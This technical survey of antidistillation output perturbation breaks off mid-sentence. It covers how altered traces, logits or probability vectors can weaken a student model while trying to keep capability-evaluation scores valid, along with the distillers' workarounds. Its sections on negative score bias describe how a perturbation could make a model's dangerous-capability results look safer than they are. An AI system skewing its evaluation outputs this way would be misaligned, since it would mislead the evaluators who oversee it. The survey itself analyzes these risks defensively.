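# Perturbing model outputs to poison distillation while keeping evaluation results valid

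## Distillation from released outputs and the problem it poses for evaluations between rivals

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But anyone who can collect enough of a model's outputs can also distill it without the owner's consent, gaining some of its abilities for far less than the owner spent developing them. Output perturbation is a defense in which the owner deliberately changes the outputs the teacher releases so that a student trained on them learns less. For language models, this is usually called antidistillation.

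Changing a model's outputs to make them less useful for distillation may also make them less useful for other purposes. A slightly worse answer is a nuisance to an ordinary customer. But if the outputs are test answers and a rival company or government is waiting for the result, a changed answer can make that result wrong. The challenge is to make the outputs worse for training without invalidating the test.

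### What a student learns from

The richest material is the teacher's full set of probabilities. An image classifier computes a probability for every category it knows, perhaps 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck. A student that learns to match the whole vector finds out from one picture that this cat looks a little like a dog and hardly at all like a truck. If the teacher gives category $k$ the probability $q_k$ and the student gives it $p_k$, training lowers the loss

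$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k,$$

which is smallest when the two vectors agree. A teacher that releases only its top label in effect sends a 1 for cat and zeros for everything else. The loss shrinks to $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$, and the information about dogs and trucks is gone.

Language models work the same way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, ordinary training on text left the 3-billion-parameter model brittle, verbose and prone to repeating itself endlessly. Training it on the probabilities of a larger Mistral model made it less verbose and stabilized the later stages of training.

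Outsiders usually see only the text, so a distiller (the party that collects the outputs and trains the student) usually has to make do with that. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning. In the notation of *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), the student with parameters $\theta$ minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i, r_i \mid x_i),$$

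where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the teacher's final answer, and $r_i$ the reasoning trace, meaning the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The logarithm of a sequence's probability is a sum over its tokens, so every token in the trace is a small lesson of its own.

This is largely why traces teach more than bare answers. The answer to a contest problem may be a single integer, while its trace can run to thousands of tokens and show which cases to try, where to check the arithmetic and when to give up on an approach. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the explanation matters. They sorted solutions to the same 500 mathematics problems into five grades, from bare steps to full, self-checking reasoning, and trained a student on each grade. The best grade beat the worst by about 15 percentage points on AIME24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics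 contest, and by about 12 points on a 500-question test. Students trained on better solutions also tended to write more, so some of the gain may come from longer rather than better organized thinking.

Correct answers seem to matter less in distillation than one would expect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 1,000 traces from a Google model. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct, yet the student still improved a great deal. A defender who corrupted the final answers but not the reasoning would probably gain little.

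Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. They explain this using pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Distillation raised pass@k for large $k$, which means the student could now solve more problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes reliable. They ran the combined training only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but large developers use the same sequence,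 and its effect matters for any defense that researchers judge straight after distillation.

Distillers can also use outputs directly in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillers who used the company's Claude models to write practice tasks or to grade another model's answers against a rubric.

### When a rival sets the test

Suppose an AI company or government wants to know whether a rival's model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems. The evaluator, the party entitled to the result, doesn't want to hand over its test, because a leaked test soon becomes worthless. The model's owner doesn't want to hand over the model either, since a leak can't be undone. One option is to run the test in an enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed software and proves to outsiders which software ran.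 The model attempts the tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and the enclave releases a score.

Tests of hacking ability also produce transcripts of the model's work. *Cybench* (2024) takes its tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find a hidden string, the flag. The model writes a response that includes a command, a Linux machine runs the command, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. The transcript is the full record of this loop.

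An evaluator has good reason to ask for the transcripts, because a grader that looks only for the flag gives the same mark to a model that exploited the intended weakness and to one that found the string by chance in a forgotten file. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticizes developers who train hacking agents for accepting transcripts because they end in a flag, without examining how the agent got it. This is a greater concern in a test between rivals, because the owner may prefer a particular result.

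But a transcript good enough to check is also good enough to train on. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* that training on a few hundred successful transcripts from security challenges made open models clearly better on three hacking tests, including Cybench. Commercial rivals may already be doing something similar. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, then harvested solutions from an American competitor's model. Anthropic adds that in its own research, a student distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little on those subjects. It gives no numbers, so the size of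 the effect is hard to judge. If Anthropic is right, a model's owner cannot protect itself just by withholding transcripts on sensitive topics.

An output perturbation in this setting therefore has to meet two requirements: the student should learn less, and the score should stay what it would have been. For the first, the natural measure is student accuracy, the share of test questions that the trained student answers correctly, compared with the accuracy of the same student after training on unaltered outputs. For the second, let $S_{\text{on}}$ be the score of the defended teacher (the teacher as outsiders see it, with the perturbation switched on) and $S_{\text{off}}$ the score without the perturbation. The score bias is

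$$b = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{on}}] - \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{off}}].$$

The expectations average over the randomness in the model's answers and in the perturbation. The bias can be zero even when answers change, as long as the changes cancel out on average or affect only parts of the answers that aren't graded. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a negative bias is the greater concern because it makes the model look safer than it is, and an owner might be content with that.

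This second requirement separates the evaluation from the commercial case. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on Chinese companies' distillation campaigns (2026) recommends that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A company can do that to a fraudulent account because it owes the account holder nothing. In an evaluation between rivals, the suspected distiller is also the party entitled to an accurate result.

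How well a perturbation protects the teacher depends on what the distiller does with the outputs. A passive distiller queries each prompt once and trains on the responses. An adaptive distiller responds to the defense by filtering out suspicious outputs, weighting some outputs more than others, repeating queries to compare the answers, or training the student further. The agencies report that the accused companies have built quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures, so the adaptive distiller is the realistic case. An evaluator who receives transcripts from an enclave may not be able to repeat queries freely, but it can still filter the outputs and train the student further. The defender also doesn't know which student the outputs will train, so many methods tune the perturbation against a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown one.

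### How many outputs are worth having

If distillation needed millions of outputs, a test with a few hundred tasks would give a rival almost nothing useful. The reported commercial campaigns do run to millions. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese developers MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). By September, it had counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, 23 million from Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and put the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, targeting several American developers. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

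These are accusations from interested parties. China's embassy called the White House's version "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Even if every attribution is right, the counts measure traffic, not training data. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, and most of them went into cleaning up traces that Zhipu already had. Moonshot's traffic included requests from its own customers, which it passed to Claude and answered with Claude's replies. But Anthropic also says that its own experiments got significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Those gains may not last. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

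Academic work gives a much lower figure for the amount of data a distiller needs. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and traces and picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter open model on them took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME24, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. Training on a random 1,000 traces from the same pool gave an AIME24 score of only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%.

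AIME24 has only 30 questions, so scores of 50.0% and 53.3% differ by one right answer, which is too little to distinguish the small set from the full one. The untrained model's score is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues, who averaged over 16 attempts per question, measured the same model at 16.5%. Still, the jump after training is too large to be noise, and they also found a large gain. Training on 817 selected examples brought that model to 57.1%, while 114,000 less carefully selected ones brought it to 50.2%. Their examples included solutions by human experts, so this was not distillation alone. In a cleaner comparison, they took traces only from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the questions. Training on 500 traces from past contest problems gave 51.5%, about 16 points more than training on 500 traces from easy ones.

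Later work mostly refines how traces are selected. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) shows that a distiller can identify difficult traces from their first 100 tokens. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) develops a way to predict a trace's value before the teacher finishes writing it, and notes that adding data without selection can make a student worse. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), the gains leveled off beyond about 1,000 samples.

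For agents, which work through long tasks with tools, the most striking result comes from Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*. They recorded 78 sessions in which GPT-5 and a human collaborator completed software and research tasks, at an average of 42,400 tokens each, and trained the open model GLM-4.5 on them. Its score on a benchmark called AgencyBench rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A set of 10,000 transcripts from another source got it only to 47.8%. I would not put much weight on the 73.5%, however

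AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and one of them, a web version of the board game Gomoku, closely matches the paper's example query. On other tests, without the tool environment used in training, the score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

Small training sets also don't bring a student level with the best. DeepSeek's own distilled model, the same size as the s1 student, was trained on 800,000 traces and scored 72.6% on AIME24, far above the score of the student trained on 1,000. Agent developers also still want large amounts of data. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes suitable agent transcripts as scarce, and its developers built more than a million task instances to produce their own. This scarcity gives a rival a reason to value the transcripts of a good test.

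| Collection | Number of outputs |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, May to July 2026 (Anthropic) | over 151 million |
| Three developers' exchanges with Claude, February 2026 report (Anthropic) | over 16 million |
| Traces behind DeepSeek's distilled model (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 800,000 |
| Selected traces in s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1,000 |
| Selected examples in LIMO (Ye and colleagues) | 817 |
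| Tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a hacking test (Zhuo and colleagues) | 192 |
| Agent transcripts in LIMI (Xiao and colleagues) | 78 |
| Tasks in Cybench (Zhuo and colleagues) | 40 |

A typical capability test falls at the bottom of this range, but evaluators often run each task several times. Ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks produce 400 transcripts, and a few such tests together produce more than a thousand. Test designers also choose tasks for difficulty and variety, the qualities that made the small training sets work.

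How much a rival would gain depends on what its model already knows. When Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size on their 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on AIME24, which suggests that the examples mostly drew out knowledge the newer model already had. A rival AI developer is likely to start with a strong model, so it could also gain a lot from a few examples. In *Hint Tuning*, however, students learned more from their own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose style of reasoning was too different from theirs. A rival close to the frontier might likewise find most of an evaluation's transcripts redundant. The valuable ones would be those for tasks its own model cannot yet do, which it can identify by running that model on the same test.

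## What theory says a perturbation can and cannot do

To protect both the transcript and the score, the owner has to change something a student would learn from without changing what the grader marks. Basic probability shows when both are possible and what each requires giving up, but not how well a particular method will work.

### Why the distribution has to change

The first argument is plain reasoning, not a published result. Suppose a distiller sends the teacher $N$ prompts, collects one independent answer to each, and trains a student on them. The student's accuracy depends only on that training set and on the randomness of training. If the defended teacher gives every possible answer the same probability as the undefended teacher, then every possible training set is as likely as before. The student's average accuracy is therefore unchanged, whatever training method the distiller uses.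 A perturbation that lowers this average must change the probabilities of some outputs.

"Output" here means everything the teacher releases, including any probabilities published alongside the text. An owner who distorted only the probabilities would still change the distribution of the output.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that nearly all published tests of these defenses assume one answer per prompt. They separate a distiller's data budget, the number of distinct prompts it has, from its query budget, the number of requests it can make. Ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks give a data budget of 40 and a query budget of 400. The same-distribution argument still holds when a distiller repeats prompts, but only if the repeated answers are independent of one another.

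*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that breaks that independence. The provider sorts prompts into groups of similar meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent from each group. The group and the count determine the random seed used to sample the answer. A single account gets a fresh seed every time, so its answers have exactly the usual distribution. But the third algebra question from one account shares a seed with the third algebra question from every other account, so a distiller who pools many accounts collects near-duplicates.

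In the simplest version, with $K$ accounts making $T$ requests each, the standard bound on the gap between the student's loss on its training data and on new data shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ for coupled answers, instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$ for independent ones. With 50 accounts, this makes the bound about seven times larger. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter student's score rose from 44% to 73% after training on independent answers, but only to 63% after training on coupled ones.

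This helps little when one rival evaluates another's model. An evaluator that receives all outputs through one channel counts as one account, so it would see no change and the owner would gain no protection. If the owner also coupled the evaluator's repeated attempts, the expected score would stay correct, but additional attempts would reduce its noise less. Diao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and advise providers to offer uncoupled access to researchers who run large evaluations from many accounts.

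### Changing the output without changing the mark

Let $g(x,y)$ be the mark, between 0 and 1, that a grader gives to output $y$ on task $x$. If a perturbation moves probability only among outputs with the same mark on each task, the expected score can't change. On a pass-or-fail task, any net movement of probability between passing and failing outputs changes that task's expected score. These changes might cancel across tasks, but the owner can't count on that, and an evaluator who reads the results task by task would still be misled.

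A perturbation that reliably preserves the score therefore has the form

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x)\; q(y \mid x, m),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the undefended teacher, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ is the defended one, and $m$ is the mark that $y$ earns. The first factor, the chance of earning each mark, has to stay as it was. The defender can choose the second factor freely.

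The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) fits this form. It deletes influential sentences from a finished reasoning trace and keeps the final answer. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the teacher's accuracy necessarily stayed at 54.7% no matter how many sentences the method deleted, because the grader checked only the answer.

But whether two outputs are equivalent depends on the grader. Hartman and colleagues also had an AI judge rate the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. Its average overall rating fell from 4.62 out of 5 with no deletions to 2.56 with up to 30 deletions. An evaluator who reads transcripts to check how a model found a flag is more like this judge than like the answer checker, and the more closely they read, the fewer changes will leave their grade the same.

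A correct answer is also training signal. Any output that passes contains what the grader requires, and the distiller can keep that part and discard the rest. How much the student gains from it varies widely by benchmark. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo et al., 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student on bare question–answer pairs. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.8% to only 3.4%, while students trained on the outputs of commercial frontier models reached 52% to 55%. On MATH, its score rose from 1.0% to 11.3%, close to the 12.1% to 16.3% reached with the frontier models' outputs. The low starting scores suggest that some of each gain came from learning the expected format.

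When one rival tests another's model, the final answers may be even less useful to the evaluator, because it wrote the questions and already has the answer key. For example, it learns nothing from seeing a flag that it hid itself. The tension is much worse when the graded output is itself valuable, such as a working exploit for a weakness that nobody had exploited before. Every output that passes such a test contains a working exploit, so no perturbation that preserves the pass can remove it. To keep the exploit from the evaluator, the model's owner has to withhold the output and release only the score.

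### The distillation game

Within those limits, which outputs should a defender suppress? Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the teacher and an adaptive student. They start from a value function $v(x,y)$, a number that measures how much training on output $y$ helps the student. One version is

$$v(x,y) = -\,u \cdot w_{x,y},$$

where $u$ is the gradient of the student's loss on the tasks the distiller cares about, and $w_{x,y}$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the student gives to $y$, both taken before training starts. Training on $y$ nudges the student's parameters in the direction of $w_{x,y}$, and the formula estimates how much that nudge lowers the loss. In practice the defender computes the value on a proxy student.

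Both players have limited room to move, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when the two distributions are identical, grows as they separate, and is infinite if some output is possible under $P$ but impossible under $Q$. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For example, the divergence between a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a fair coin is about 0.02 nats.

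The teacher's fidelity budget $\varepsilon$ limits the average divergence of the defended teacher from the undefended one. The student's adaptation budget $\rho$ limits how far the distiller can shift its effective training distribution, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, away from the outputs it received. A passive distiller has $\rho = 0$. The full game is

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}} \; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_{\text{eff}}}\big[v(x,y)\big],$$

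with each player inside its budget. The teacher moves first, and the student responds to what the teacher releases.

Allouah and colleagues prove that the best response on each side is an exponential tilt:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{eff}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}.$$

The teacher makes useful outputs less likely, and the student gives them more weight. The constants $\lambda$ and $\eta$ grow with the budgets.

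The proof rests on one identity. Call the tilted distribution $\pi_\lambda$ and its normalizing constant $Z$. Then for any other distribution $\pi$ on the same prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v] + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{\lambda} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \log Z.$$

The teacher minimizes the left side, which is the value it gives away plus a penalty for departing from its normal behavior. On the right, only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. The student's formula follows the same way with the sign reversed. Two existing defenses, antidistillation sampling and product-of-experts sampling, approximate the teacher's tilt with different value functions.

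Suppose the teacher would write either of two traces with equal probability, one with value 1 and the other with value 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the useful trace drops from 50% to 27%, at a cost of 0.11 nats. Substituting the teacher's formula into the student's gives

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(\eta - \lambda) v(x,y)}.$$

A student with $\eta = 1$ gets back to 50–50, which in this example requires an adaptation budget of only 0.12 nats. Reweighting wastes some of the data because the student relies on fewer examples, but here it wastes only about a fifth. So a distiller who shares the defender's idea of what is useful can largely undo a mild tilt. To do lasting damage, the defender has to make useful outputs so rare that the distiller collects hardly any, and that requires a large fidelity budget.

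The theorem gives each side's best reply to a fixed opponent, rather than a solution to the full game. It also takes the value function as given and assumes a finite set of possible outputs, which is harmless for text of limited length. The teacher's formula minimizes the value of the outputs as released, so it is the right defense against a passive distiller. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies. In that game, a teacher that expects the distiller to reweight the outputs minimizes the average of $\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}$, which requires suppressing the most valuable outputs more heavily than the simple tilt does. The practical defenses don't do this, and they tilt one token at a time because nobody can compute the exact rule over whole outputs.

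The value function gives each output a fixed worth, but in practice that worth depends on what the student has already learned. A second trace that teaches the same trick is worth less than the first, and an output that is useless to a beginner may help the student later in training. The student in the game can only reweight the outputs it has. It can't choose new prompts, query again, rewrite traces or follow distillation with reinforcement learning, as large developers do. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat the leakage they measure as a lower bound. The game's payoff is $v$, not student accuracy, so the theorem describes the form of a good defense but doesn't establish how much a student will learn.

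Hartman and colleagues set up a broader game that drops several of these restrictions. The defender picks a dataset $\tilde{D}$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{B}$, and the distiller picks any training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$, including whatever cleaning it does first:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{B}} \; \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{D}); x)\big].$$

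This is closer to the real problem, but it has no closed-form solution, and they leave open how much any defense can achieve in it.

Neither game protects the score directly. A KL budget limits every kind of change, whether or not it would affect the score. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the teacher's accuracy fall by at most a small margin. This one-sided limit suits a company whose customers won't object to better answers. An evaluator needs a limit in both directions, because a perturbation that raises the score also makes it wrong.

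### How far a limited change can move the score

A KL budget does limit score bias, though weakly. The derivation takes three steps. For any mark between 0 and 1, the expected mark under two distributions can differ by no more than their total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, caps that distance at $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. Averaging over tasks can only tighten this, because the square root is concave. So if the whole output has an average budget of $\varepsilon$ nats, the score bias $b$ satisfies

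$$|b| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

A budget of 0.02 nats allows a bias of up to $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points, and a budget of 0.005 nats allows up to 5 points. Halving the maximum bias requires dividing the budget by four, so guaranteeing a bias of at most 1 point requires a budget of only 0.0002 nats.

These budgets cover the entire output, and divergence adds up over tokens. A change averaging 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over a 1,000-token answer. The bound then allows a bias of 71 points, which makes it practically useless. It is even looser for agents, because the sum includes everything the model writes in a session.

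The same inequality limits the damage to the student. A training set of $N$ independent outputs has $N$ times the divergence of one output, so the perturbation can change expected student accuracy by at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon/2}$, which is $\sqrt{N}$ times the limit on score bias. The bound holds for every training method, passive or adaptive.

| Budget per output (nats) | Most the score can move | Most a student can lose, 40 outputs | Most a student can lose, 400 outputs |
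|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 63 points | no limit |
| 0.005 | 5 points | 32 points | no limit |
| 0.0002 | 1 point | 6 points | 20 points |

The bottom row limits an owner who relies on a small KL budget alone to keep the score within 1 point. With a 40-transcript release, that owner can't lower a student's score by more than 6 points, and will probably lower it by much less. The factor of $\sqrt{N}$ helps the defender when the training set is large, because a shift too small to matter in the average score can add up across many transcripts, but evaluations produce small sets.

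Most perturbations will move the score by less than the bound, which assumes that the defender uses all of the allowed divergence to change marks. The divergence between two output distributions is exactly the sum of two parts, one from changes in how often each mark occurs and one from changes among outputs with the same mark. Only the first part can move the score. Deleting sentences from a trace after the answer is fixed may add hundreds of nats of divergence without changing an answer-only score.

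For a small tilt on a single pass-or-fail task, the bias is approximately

$$b \approx -\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\; r\, \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the undefended pass rate and $r$ is the correlation between an output's value to the student and its mark. The worst case needs $r = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, and the biased coin above shows that the bound is then nearly exact. If usefulness has little to do with correctness, the bias is small. The s1 student, which improved a great deal on traces that were only about half correct, gives some reason to expect a modest correlation. Where the correlation is positive, the tilt lowers the score.

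A bias of a few percentage points can still be serious in a test for dangerous capabilities, where successes may be rare. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a perturbation with a KL budget of 0.02 nats can cut that rate to about 1.3%. The drop is less than 4 points, but it removes about three-quarters of the successes. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 40% to about 12%. A budget of 0.051 nats is enough to remove every success. Evaluators should therefore not accept a low KL budget as proof that a perturbation is harmless.

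A defender who knows the grader could avoid the problem by shifting probability only among outputs that receive the same mark. Within both the correct and the incorrect outputs, the defender would make the most instructive ones less likely and the least instructive ones more likely, keeping the overall pass rate fixed. But the defender must know an output's mark before deciding how to change its probability, which generally isn't possible with a method that adjusts one token at a time.

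### Removing information from the probabilities

A different line of theory asks how much information the outputs carry beyond the answer. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, apply it to teachers that release logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Let $X$ be the prompt and the text so far, $Y$ the correct next token, and $Z$ the logits. They aim to minimize the conditional mutual information

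$$I(X;Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Z, Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is the amount that the logits reveal about the context to someone who already knows the correct token.

*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Hamidi and Yang, 2025) measures how much an image classifier's probability vectors vary among pictures with the same label. If every cat picture produced the same vector, a student model would learn nothing from the vectors about how one cat differs from another. The paper calls a model undistillable if no student trained on its outputs beats a similar student trained without a teacher on slightly softened labels.

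Fang and colleagues multiply the logits by a learned matrix, $Z' = MZ$, and prove that

$$I(X;Z' \mid Y) \le I(X;Z \mid Y).$$

This guarantee is weak. Processing $Z$ alone cannot add information about $X$, so the inequality holds for any matrix, including one that leaves the logits unchanged. If the matrix is invertible, the two sides are equal, because anyone who knows the matrix can recover the original logits. The paper's matrix is the identity plus a low-rank correction, and matrices of that form are usually invertible.

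The information measure itself also has a problem. Ye, Hamidi and Yang compute it for a label drawn at random from the probabilities, so it shrinks as the probability vectors grow more alike. Fang and colleagues compute it for the logit vector $Z$, which the context $X$ determines completely. If no two contexts give exactly the same logits, then $Z$ identifies $X$ and the information is at its maximum, even if the differences between logits are too small for any student to use.

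The defense therefore relies on its training loss rather than on the theorem. One term of the loss raises the probability of the correct token, to preserve the teacher's accuracy. The other computes the updates that a proxy student would make from the original and altered logits, and pushes the two updates apart. In one run the angle between them settled at about 102 degrees, so the update from the altered logits slightly opposed the original one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof connecting this second term to the information they set out to reduce.

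Even a perfect solution would leave the distiller with ordinary training on correct text, because the information reaches zero when the logits reveal only the correct token. In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter student was tested on a 500-question selection from MATH. It scored 49.4% after training on correct solutions alone, 50.8% with the original logits added and 44.0% with the altered ones. Missing information can't explain a score below 49.4%, so the altered logits must have harmed the student's training. But a distiller who notices the harm can ignore the logits and return to 49.4%, so the defense can then remove only the 1.4 points that the original logits added.

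The teacher's own accuracy on those questions fell from 53.8% to 50.4% because it generated its answers from the altered logits. An owner could keep the score intact by choosing each token from the original logits and publishing the altered logits alongside it, but the text would then be just as useful for training as the undefended teacher's.

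## Laboratory tests on image classifiers that return altered probabilities

Publishing altered probabilities alongside an unaltered answer predates antidistillation. In the late 2010s, researchers tried it on image classifiers that companies sell as online services. A customer uploads a picture and gets back a probability for each class. A distiller uploads tens of thousands of pictures, which needn't have much to do with the classifier's job, and trains a student on the probabilities returned. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent 50,000 queries to a classifier that scored 80.0% on Caltech256, a set of pictures in 256 categories. Their best student, which started from a network already trained on other photographs, reached 74.6%.

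Many customers care mainly about the top class, but a distiller benefits from the whole vector of probabilities. Defenders therefore looked for ways to make the vector less useful for distillation without changing its largest entry.

### Perturbations that keep the top class

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed the reverse sigmoid. Let $y_j$ be the teacher's probability for class $j$, and let $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the sigmoid function, whose inverse $s^{-1}$ turns a probability into log-odds. The service returns

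$$\hat{y}_j = \alpha\Big[\,y_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the perturbation, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the vector so that it sums to 1. The term in round brackets is positive for probabilities above one half and negative for those below. The formula therefore moves probability from a dominant class to the unlikely ones.

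If the owner sets $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the earlier cat picture's probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck become 0.65, 0.35 and 0.42 before rescaling. Dividing each by their total gives 0.46 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.29 for truck.

Cat still has the highest probability, so a test that counts correct labels gives the same score. But dog and truck have swapped places, so a student trained to match these probabilities learns that the cat looks more like a truck than like a dog.

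The perturbation also ruins calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the pictures to which it gives a top probability of 90% should belong to the top class. The defended classifier reports 46% on these pictures but is still right about 90% of the time. A customer who sends every result below 50% to a human checker would send this picture unnecessarily. An evaluator who measures accuracy would see no score bias, but one who uses the logarithmic loss, $-\log \hat{y}_{\text{cat}}$, would see the loss rise from 0.11 to 0.78 on this picture.

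The distiller can easily get around the defense by discarding the altered probabilities and training on the unchanged label, "cat".

The reverse sigmoid worked well against a distiller who trains on the altered probability vectors without modifying them. Lee and colleagues tested it on five image datasets and on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, and measured how often the student gave the same label as the undefended teacher.

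| Data | Teacher accuracy, off → on | Student agreement, off → on | Student accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% → 99% | 93% → 68% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87% → 87% | 95% → 70% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 75% → 73% | 82% → 40% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 43% → 43% | 48% → 2% | 2% |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 51% → 51% | 62% → 37% | 31% |
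| IMDB (film reviews) | 81% → 81% | 84% → 60% | 60% |

CIFAR-10 is an exception to the rule that the top class stays the same. At the chosen defense strength, the defended teacher gave the same label as the undefended one on only 85% of the pictures, although its accuracy fell by just 2 percentage points. Most of the changed labels must have either replaced one wrong answer with another or been new errors and corrections that offset each other. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed most of these changes.

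### Perturbations that spend some accuracy

A defender willing to return a few wrong top labels can do more damage. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, call defenses that allow this "accuracy-constrained", because the owner sets a minimum accuracy, and those that keep the top class unchanged "accuracy-preserving".

Prediction poisoning comes in both forms. When a student with parameters $w$ and probabilities $p_k$ trains on a vector $y$, it moves in the direction

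$$\sum_k y_k \nabla_w \log p_k = G^{\mathsf T} y,$$

where row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the direction that makes class $k$ more likely. The defense looks for an altered vector $\tilde{y}$ that turns this direction as far as possible from the true one:

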